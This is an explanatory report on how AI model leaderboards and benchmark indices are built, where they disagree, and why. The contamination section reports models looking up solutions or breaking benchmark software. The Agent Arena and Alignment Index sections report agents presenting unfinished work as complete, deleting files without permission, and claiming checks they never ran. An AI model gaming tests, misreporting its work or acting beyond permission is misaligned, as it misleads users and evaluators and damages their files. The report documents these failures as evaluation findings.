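| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 (v4.0) | 46 (v4.1) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 (v4.0) | 42 (v4.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 (v4.0) | 44 (v4.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 (v4.1.1) | 36 (v4.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 (v4.1.1) | 38 (v4.3) |

MiMo led DeepSeek V4 Pro by about two points before the June change and trailed it by two afterwards. In the scores Willison relayed in August, the updated DeepSeek model was a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. In Artificial Analysis's published results for version 4.3, the DeepSeek model was two points behind. Both sets of tests were reasonable, so leads this small reflect the choice of tests more than differences between the models.

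The simplest safeguard is to compare scores only within one version. Raschka, who lists the index in a gallery of model designs, labels his breakdown of the scores with the version whose weights he used. Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which puts models on one continuous scale so they can be compared over time. Delaying updates also has a drawback. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, it said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during several major launches, but models were now improving too fast to wait.

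### Answers that models may already know

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can make a popular test unreliable. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and for each one a model has to write a fix that passes the benchmark's tests. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

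OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 that had flawed tests. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a model can happen to write the fix that a narrow test accepts. But a model that remembered the original fixes would pass all of them, so a score this high is hard to interpret.

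Models can also look up an answer or exploit the test's software instead of solving the task. This also happened on SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes changes to the environment that kept agents from finding existing solutions. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete and that the standard copies of the benchmark may still be vulnerable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. A sudden jump on one test, without similar gains on related ones, is a good reason to read the full record of what the model did. On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis scans these records and gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution.

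New questions give a more direct check on whether scores are inflated. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it removed 600 published questions and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average on a scale from −100 to 100, with a median drop of 0.6. This suggests that the old scores were not badly inflated, especially since the revision also removed easy questions, which would itself lower scores. But the published questions were only a tenth of the old set, so memorising them could not have helped much.

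### Private questions and their cost

Keeping a test's questions or answers secret makes it harder to train on them. Private tests made up 20% of the Intelligence Index in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Some risk remains, because testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers to get the model's answers.

Version 5.0 also widened the lead of closed models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.0, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. This may be because closed models were better at the new tasks, not because open models had been relying on public tests. Kimi trailed the leaders most on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%), and it came first on a third, Terminal-Bench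 4.0.

Outsiders can't check a benchmark's questions when they are secret. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. So the old benchmark was still useful for comparing models, but it understated how much mathematics they could do.

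A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of its questions. Artificial Analysis released a new public subset of AA-Omniscience, which it calibrated so that models perform about as well on it as on the private questions. Readers can inspect the sample for errors, but it will gradually lose its value as a test.

Independent audits are another remedy. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, in which it grades benchmarks as Verified or Flawed if there is enough information to decide. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a batch of reviews that month, one benchmark was graded Verified, three were graded Flawed, and four others lacked enough information for a grade.

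Epoch AI's index includes tests with known problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page grades that benchmark as Flawed, but it is among the 59 in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index also includes both the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, so a model with results on both would have much of the same mathematics counted twice. Old tests help to link models from different years, but contamination can raise the scores of many models, and the fit can't filter out this shared error as noise.

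### The same model under different conditions

Even on a sound test, the same model can get very different scores depending on its effort setting. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points at maximum effort. At low effort it scored 35, one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. The top three models were only 3 points apart, so the effort setting affected the score far more than the choice among them.

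Effort also affects cost. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. The score gap between low and maximum effort is growing, at least on this index. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap widened from 20 points in version 4.3 of the index to 29 in version 5.0, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. A company that runs a model at low effort to save money should look up the score for that setting.

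The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also vary on tests without a harness. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* relays a comparison in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the prompt and settings. The company that hosts the model can also affect scores greatly.

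This makes developers' own figures hard to compare, though not necessarily dishonest. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google reported 86.4%. For Mistral Large, Epoch's result of 51.3% was higher than the developer's 48.6%. Both differences were roughly within normal sampling error. The gap was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the model works through many steps. The blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (gu-log, 2026) gives GPT-5.1's score as 68% in Epoch's harness and 76.3% in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI may have used a harness that suited its model better, in which case its score is useful to someone who will use the same harness.

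The rule for scoring repeated attempts has an even larger effect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Its score is 60% if the tester averages over attempts, 99% if one success in five attempts is enough, and 8% if all five must succeed. Artificial Analysis averages over attempts in its main index, but AA-AnalystAgent, a separate test of data analysis, requires five successes out of five. That stricter rule suits a business that needs the same task done correctly every day.

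Time limits and access to tools can also determine a model's score. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis stopped programs in SciCode, a scientific coding test, after 60 seconds and marked some slow but correct ones as failures. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds. It lets models run code on CritPt's physics problems but gives them no tools for HLE-Diamond, so an HLE score that a developer obtained with web search would not be comparable to Artificial Analysis's score.

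Using one tester for all models removes many of these differences, but the tester still has to choose a harness. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode in Stirrup, its own harness, and both Terminal-Bench tests in mini-swe-agent. If a developer trained its model to work with different tools, these scores may understate how well the model performs for that developer's customers. Someone who plans to use the developer's coding product should test the product itself.

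### Models that grade their relatives

A model used as a judge may rate answers in its own style more highly, which could favour models from the same company. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index used a single judge, one of Google's Gemini models, to compare answers on GDPval-AA, its test of office work. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7, none of them made by Google, took the top places. This is some evidence against a large bias, but Gemini models might have ranked lower with another judge.

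Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has used mixed panels for such comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, the judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The system picks only one of them to decide each comparison and balances how often it uses each.

Suppose that each judge chooses its own maker's model in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers and is otherwise fair. A single judge would give its maker an advantage of about 70 rating points over every competitor. With the panel, each of the three makers would win about 53% of its comparisons with an equally good model from outside the panel, an advantage of 23 points. Their advantages over each other would cancel out. The panel would therefore be fair among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but would put Meta and Moonshot, which have no judge on it, at a disadvantage. An advantage of 23 rating points on AA-Briefcase would add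 only about 0.2 points to a model's Intelligence Index score.

Artificial Analysis also uses Crowd-BT, a rating method that accounts for each judge's reliability. This helps when a judge makes random mistakes, but a judge that consistently favours one company can still look reliable. A better check for favouritism would be to refit the ratings without each judge in turn and see whether its maker's models score lower.

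The panels cover only part of the index. According to Artificial Analysis, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, grade tests that make up 45% of version 5.0.1. The risk of bias towards OpenAI is highest on GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, which together make up 20% of the index, because a Luna model checks the work against a list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode in October, so any such bias was not enough to put an OpenAI model first.

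A change of judge can noticeably affect a model's score. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave three of these grading jobs to Luna, which it chose for its agreement with human graders. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, almost as much as the three points that separated the top three models in July (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Part of that gain may have come from the customer-service test, which the same release also updated.

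### Who pays the index makers

Both index makers have ties to the companies they rank. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, though Epoch AI's *Overview* stresses that the index is an independent product to which Epoch holds full rights. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, whose versions account for four of the ECI's 59 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind jointly launched a test of work with complex visual files in November 2026. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

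Index makers also depend on developers for access. Artificial Analysis announced the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June together with a test result, which suggests it had tried the model beforehand. Early access gives readers independent results at launch. But a tester that relies on early access may hesitate to offend a developer that could withdraw it.

There is no sign that any of this has changed a ranking. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI publishes its code, so a sceptic can remove FrontierMath, refit the index and see whether OpenAI's models fall. Outsiders can't repeat Artificial Analysis' private tests, so its readers have to rely more on its reputation.

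Maintaining an index may be harder than raising a model's score on it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to improve scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful tests of the best models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, replaced the tests in its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones in 2024, then retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its team explained that the leaderboard was becoming obsolete as models changed, and that continuing it could encourage developers to pursue improvements that no longer mattered.

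## Do the rankings agree with each other?

Preference leaderboards and composite indices have different weaknesses. Voters may prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong, while a composite score may be inflated if the model was trained on the test questions. If both methods put models in the same order, that order probably reflects real differences. But agreement is usually measured by correlation, which depends on which models are compared as well as on how they are ranked.

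### How to measure agreement

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. It is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Rank correlation uses only each model's position:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Rank correlation is usually better for comparing Arena with a composite, because one very weak model can dominate a Pearson correlation.

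Suppose two rankings cover 20 models and agree exactly on places 11 to 20. They order the top ten like this:

| First ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ranking | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 164, so the rank correlation is 0.88 over all 20 models, but it is only 0.01 among the top ten. The two rankings agree on the order of 168 of the 190 pairs of models, but on only 23 of the 45 pairs within the top ten, about what chance would give. Even if the two orderings of the bottom ten were just as unrelated, the overall correlation would still be about 0.75, because both rankings put the same ten models in the bottom half.

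Statisticians call this problem restricted range. If two rankings measure the same ability with independent errors of the same size, their expected correlation is:

correlation = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

When the models' abilities are spread three times as widely as the errors, this gives 0.9. Among leading models whose abilities are spread only a third as widely as the errors, it gives 0.1, even though the rankings are equally accurate in both cases.

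### Benchmarks against human preference

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) compared results on 160 benchmarks with human judgements of over 11,000 single-turn and 2,000 multi-turn conversations. More than 2,000 people took part. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations. Three kinds of human evaluation, including those for adversarial dishonesty and safety, correlated negatively with the benchmarks, and two did not correlate with them.

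The study covered many conversations but only four models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 in different sizes. Four models have just 24 possible orders, so about 7 of 160 unrelated benchmarks would match the human order perfectly by chance. With only four points, a Pearson correlation must also exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The results are decent evidence that benchmarks and people both distinguish small models from large ones in the same family, but weak evidence about rival models of similar strength.

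Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from August 2026 and Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November have at least 34 models in common, and the rank correlation across those 34 is 0.81. This uses Claude Opus 4.8's mid-November place. The agreement does not come from Arena's votes being counted in the ECI, since Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the index.

Splitting the 34 models by their ECI scores gives a much less consistent picture.

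| Models | Range of ECI scores | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 137.5 to 161.0 | 0.81 |
| Highest 12 | 149.6 to 161.0 | 0.69 |
| Middle 12 | 144.2 to 147.1 | 0.10 |
| Lowest 10 | 137.5 to 143.8 | 0.39 |

The rankings agree least in the middle group, whose scores are less than three points apart, and most in the group with the widest range. These groups are small, so the figures are rough. Still, when two models are a point apart on the ECI, Arena can't be relied on to rank them in the same order.

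Nine of the ten OpenAI models in the comparison rank lower on Arena than on ECI. GPT-5.2, for example, is 6th of the 34 models on ECI and 16th on Arena. The exception is GPT-4.1, which ranks ten places higher on Arena and, unlike the other nine, does not reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5, which also lacks that step, did better on Arena than o3-mini even though Ho and colleagues estimated that it was less capable (2.09 against 2.29 on their original scale). In November, GPT-4.5 was 96th on Arena and o3-mini was 215th. Voters may value something in these models' conversation that the tests don't measure, but ten models from one company aren't enough to establish the cause.

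### Is one dimension enough?

If one general ability explained every score, any sensible set of tests would produce nearly the same order. Researchers often check this with principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If every pair of k standardised tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

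share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of tests in a set of ten has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance in standardized scores. If the correlation is 0.1, it explains 19%. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, it explains 10%.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first principal component explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and the first three about 97%. The models studied differed greatly in size, which tends to raise the correlations between benchmarks. The first component would probably explain less of the variation among the leading models in any one month.

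The ECI, which gives each model a single capability value, also fits most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Their capability values predicted METR's time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) better than most single benchmarks did. The values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

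The remaining errors vary by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 when it applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. It named the second component "Claudiness" because Claude models stood out as good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

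An August 2026 extension of the ECI uses four abilities instead of one and includes groups of people as test-takers. A single scale can't describe both people and models well, because most people get nearly everything right on puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The abilities came from the fit, and the extension's makers named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

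This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. But some of that improvement probably comes from including people and the puzzles they find easy, so it may overstate how much four abilities help when comparing models. The data were also sparse, covering only 6% of possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that groups of experts are at least as good as less expert ones and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic capabilities. There is good evidence for more than one ability, but much less for these particular four.

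Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. The mathematics score is more useful than the general score to someone who needs a model for mathematics.

### What a common factor can mean

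A strong first component shows that one number can summarise much of the difference between models and help predict unmeasured scores, but it does not show that the models have one underlying ability. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores are correlated because both increase with age. Model size and training compute could similarly make benchmark scores correlate, since larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many unrelated things.

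Another possible cause is that every large developer trains its models for coding, mathematics and factual knowledge at the same time, so a new model can improve at all three even if none of those skills helps the others. Epoch AI raised this possibility in its work on Claudiness. Correlations can't rule it out, however many models they cover.

Experiments that change one part of a model's training are more informative. Singh and colleagues found that training a small model on Arena conversations raised its results on ArenaHard but not on MMLU, although better models generally do well on both. A developer that trains heavily for one kind of test could weaken that test's correlation with the others in the same way.

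### The boards in November 2026

The table compares four leading models in mid to late November. It uses Arena's overall text leaderboard, its ranking for software and IT prompts, IT之家's report of the web development leaderboard, and the order in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, counting each model once at its best setting.

| Ranking | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
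|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, 22 November | 8th | 1st | 9th | Below 15th |
| Arena text, software prompts, 22 November | Below 15th | 1st | Below 15th | 15th |
| Arena web development, 9–15 November | 1st | 4th | 7th | 5th |
| Intelligence Index 5.0.1, about 13 November | 1st | 2nd | Below 2nd | Below 2nd |

Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index and Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard, but the type of task seems to matter more here than whether people or programs do the scoring. Arena's voters put Fable 5.2 first for web development, 70 points ahead of Carbon, with a margin of error of about 26 points. That lead implies that Fable 5.2 would win about 60% of decisive votes between the two. Carbon's 25-point lead in text implies that it would win about 54%.

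Rankings can differ even between two kinds of programming. Fable 5.2 ranked first for web development but outside the top fifteen for software prompts in text. Web development voters judge a page they can see and use, while a software question in chat may ask for an explanation or a short fix. Fable 5.2 ran at maximum effort in text and one level lower in web development, so the effort setting is unlikely to explain its lower rank in text.

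### Why Opus 4.8 ranked below Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Opus 4.6 was sixth on Arena's text leaderboard and Opus 4.8 was 27th. Opus 4.6 was seventh on both 18 and 22 November.

Epoch AI's scores put Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 in the opposite order. In the August table, Opus 4.8 led by 2.7 points. By late November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it scored 160, three points above Opus 4.7, and ranked 21st of 240 models.

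| Ranking | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, 9–15 November | 1503 ± 3 | 1501 ± 4 | 1482 ± 4 |
| ECI, August (range) | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) |

The current version of the Intelligence Index doesn't directly show whether Claude Opus 4.8 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6* gives no current index score for that model, and its *Claude Opus 4.8* marks the newer one as deprecated. When Opus 4.8 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61.4 points, which put it in first place, 4.1 points above Opus 4.7. In LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Opus 4.8 does better than Opus 4.6 on 12 of 14 benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which were both part of the index at the time. Opus 4.8 would therefore very probably rank above Opus 4.6 on any version of the index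 that tested both.

Arena's 21-point gap is too large for random error to explain, since the margin on the difference is only about 5 points. The ECI gap is less certain because the two models' ranges overlap heavily. But both ranges extend about 3 points below the estimate and 7.5 above it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty affects the top of the scale in general. This error would move both scores together without changing their order.

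Response length and formatting are also unlikely explanations because Arena's default scores adjust for them, though the adjustment is imperfect and would not remove an effect of tone. The effort setting probably matters little, since Arena lists both models at high effort and Opus 4.6 scored only 7 points lower without that setting.

Weakness in casual chat alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because Opus 4.8 was also outside the top fifteen for software prompts, at least 10 points behind Opus 4.6. The timing of the votes doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Arena began counting votes from direct chats shortly before Opus 4.8 came out, but Claude Fable 5 came out two weeks after Opus 4.8 and ranked sixth on 22 November.

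The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.8 improved at things that chat voters seldom test. Epoch AI lists it at 56% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from 32% for Opus 4.7, and at 66% on MirrorCode, a software engineering test, up from 31%. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 53% and Opus 4.7 scored 52%. Someone asking ordinary questions would get little benefit from the first two improvements. Voters preferred Opus 4.6, but a 21-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, which is compatible with Opus 4.8 being much better at difficult mathematics.

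### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied for first place on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, with 53 points each. Earlier that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported scores of 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, so Fable 5.1 must have made up the difference on other tests. On the ECI, Astra was a joint leader in October and Fable 5.1 was not.

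In Arena's November results, the order of Fable 5.1 and Astra depended on the task. Fable 5.1 led by at least 9 points in text overall, but Astra ranked higher on software prompts, where Fable 5.1 was outside the top fifteen. Astra also led by 22 points in web development, with a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. For this pair, unlike the two Opus models, the type of prompt explains at least part of the disagreement. For a company choosing a programming model, the web development result is more relevant than the tie on the index or Fable 5.1's lead in text overall.

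## Measuring models while people use them

A web development vote records which of two pages someone preferred, but not whether they went on to use it. Arena tried to get closer to measuring use with Agent Arena, a ranking it launched on 4 June 2026. The ranking covers Agent Mode, in which a user gives a single model a whole job and the model plans it, runs commands, searches the web and writes files. Because there is no second answer to compare, Arena bases the ranking on what the user and the model do during the work.

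In one week around the launch, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks and debugging 8.9%, which together is about the same as coding's share of Arena's chat prompts in 2025. The two settings may therefore differ more in the amount of work than in subject. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and in 8% of recent sessions the model was reading at least a million tokens by the final turn. Users downloaded files from the workspace more than 50,000 times that week.

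### Random assignment

When people choose which model to use, they may give the hardest tasks to the one they trust most. For example, four fifths of the strong model's tasks might be hard, while four fifths of the weak model's are easy.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall, users choose | Overall, random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 60% | 66% | 75% |
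| Weak model | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |

The weak model looks better when users choose which model to use, although it is worse at both easy and hard tasks. Random assignment gives each model the same mix of tasks (half easy and half hard in this example), which puts the strong model ahead by 15 points.

Agent Mode therefore picks a model at random for each session. According to Arena, it doesn't name the model even after the user gives feedback. For each signal, Arena then estimates:

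effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a model drawn evenly from all those available

If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, an even mix of them succeeds in 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena may show some models more often than others, so the calculation weights sessions to match an even mix. Without this weighting, if the best model ran 60% of the sessions and the others 20% each, the average would be 64%, and all three effects would be four points lower. The calculation also gives recent sessions more weight.

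These scores are relative to the other models on the board, so a falling score is not enough to show that a model has got worse. The first ranking came out days before Arena added Claude Opus 4.8 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5 on 10 June. If two new models with 75% success join 20 that average 60%, every existing model's score falls by about 1.4 points, even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

The system may also override random assignment and switch to another model when a response seems likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but Arena could credit an unreliable model with its replacement's work unless it excludes such sessions or counts the switch as a failure.

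The result also applies only to Arena's own harness. Arena designed the method to randomise tools, system prompts and other parts as well, which would show how much each contributes, but the first rankings varied only the main model.

### The first five signals

Arena ranked models separately on each of five signals and averaged the rankings. By 18 November, it had renamed or rewritten three of the signals, and another no longer counted towards the score.

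| Signal in June | What it measured | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approve or disapprove | Renamed task completion |
| Praise against complaint | Whether messages praising the work outnumbered complaints | Kept |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it | Rewritten to cover every turn that can be judged |
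| Bash recovery | How many further commands the model needed after causing an error | Renamed bash reliability; counts failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that does not exist | No longer in the index |

The first two signals are closest to an ordinary vote, since they depend on the user's opinion. Users form that opinion after seeing a finished spreadsheet or trying to run a program, so it should be better informed than a vote on a chat answer. But many users probably leave without clicking anything. If 30 models shared the week's sessions equally, each would have about 4,300. A success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points if every session had a verdict, but almost 5 points if only one in ten did. Users who click may also differ from those who don't.

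Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One admits its 30 failures and gets 70 approvals. The other reports success every time, and users notice only half of its failures, so it gets 85 approvals. The misleading agent would score 15 points higher on confirmed success. Arena found agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it called "bluffing", though this was rarer than openly leaving something unfinished.

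The computer reports command errors, so they don't depend on the user's judgement, but they are less directly connected to usefulness. An agent might make several harmless errors and still produce an excellent report, or run every command perfectly and answer the wrong question.

### How the definitions changed the order

The original steerability signal measured only what happened after a correction, so a model got no credit for getting a task right the first time. In this example, each model receives 100 tasks and at most one correction per task.

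| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Successful fixes after a correction | 5 of 10 | 30 of 40 |
| Original kind of score | 50% | 75% |
| Score over all turns | 95 of 110 (86%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

Model B beats model A by 25 points on the original measure but loses by 22 points when the measure includes every turn. The second ranking is more sensible, because A leaves users with five unsolved tasks and B leaves them with ten.

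Random assignment doesn't prevent this problem, because it makes only the original tasks comparable. Each model's mistakes then determine which tasks enter the score. Model A may need correcting only on very hard tasks, while model B also needs it on easy ones, where mistakes are easier to fix.

On 30 September, Arena changed the signal to include every turn it could judge and to give extra weight to repeated corrections. It explained that the old score had missed that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections. The change should therefore have helped those models even if they had not improved.

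Bash recovery had the same flaw because it used only sessions in which a command had failed in Bash, a program for running typed commands. It also treated the next successful command as a recovery, even if that command was unrelated to the error. For example, successfully printing the date after failing to open a file could count as a recovery.

The simple rules for detecting errors were also unreliable. A search that finds nothing can return an error code even though it worked, and a chain of commands can hide an early failure if the last command succeeds. On 12 October, Arena replaced these rules with a model judge that assesses each command based on its purpose and result. Arena also began to measure failures per command, so that error-free sessions helped a model's score. Many models changed position in the ranking after these changes.

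Both revisions are improvements, but they make scores from before and after hard to compare. Arena said it would publish older scores recalculated under the new definitions, which readers need to tell whether a score changed because the models improved or because the measurement did. In the meantime, Arena's help page of 18 November may confuse readers because it still describes steerability as success after a correction. An auditor should use the full signal definitions instead.

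The November version, called the Agent Arena Index, gives its four signals equal weight. Removing a signal can change a model's score even when its results on the others stay the same. A model eight points above average on four signals and exactly average at avoiding invented tools would have scored 6.4 across five signals, but scores 8 across four. Invented tools may still matter to a company whose software stops when a model calls one.

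Since August, Arena has also shown results by task category and the cost of completing a task. Cost per task is often more useful than price per token. For example, a model priced at $2 per million tokens costs $6 if it uses three million tokens on a task, while a model priced at $5 per million costs $5 if it uses one million on the same task. Agent Arena's launch data included cases in which a model with lower list prices cost more because it took extra steps or its users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

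The harness can have a similar effect. Arena tested 21 combinations of a model with one of three coding harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

Agent Arena's ranking differs from the chat ranking, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for agents but eighth for text. Chat voters had little opportunity to see whether it could recover from an error forty steps into a task.

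### The Alignment Index

On 8 October, Arena launched a separate ranking for failures that a satisfied user might miss. The Arena Alignment Index compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena defines its three signals as follows:

- Unauthorised action means going beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- False attribution means attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
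- Deceptive completion means reporting a task as complete when it isn't.

Finding these failures requires comparing the request, the model's actions and its report. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the only copy of a contract, the request and the command log show that the action was unauthorised. If the agent says it tested a program but the log contains no test, that is deceptive completion, even if the program works. The log doesn't show intent, though, because an agent that misread an error message may make the same false report as one trained to hide its failures.

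At about 16 tool calls a session, 90,000 sessions would contain about 1.4 million calls, so people are unlikely to have checked them all by hand. Any model used to help check them brings its own biases. In a separate study, Arena found that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. Deciding whether a test is missing is more objective than deciding which answer is nicer, but an auditor should still have people check a sample, including sessions where the system found no failure.

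Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of data. The 90,000 sessions would give each model about 3,300 if divided equally. If a model failed in 1% of its sessions, that rate would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the model would be hard to distinguish from one that failed in 1.4%. That difference could matter to a company running a million sessions, which would see 4,000 more failures.

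GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never made. 凤凰网 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

*AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduced Arena's general chat ranking of language models from July, which looked quite different. Claude Fable 5 was first, and the highest OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 11th. The two lists cover different months and partly different models, so they can't show exactly how much rankings by alignment and by popularity differ. But Arena's chat votes could not reflect an unauthorised deletion in a user's workspace, so a buyer who plans to give a model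 access to files should look for separate evidence on that.

### Votes inside an editor

Agent Arena asks people to bring their work to Arena's site, whereas Copilot Arena, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2025, worked inside programmers' code editors. It showed two suggested completions from unnamed models. The programmer could accept either one and carry on working, and that choice counted as a vote.

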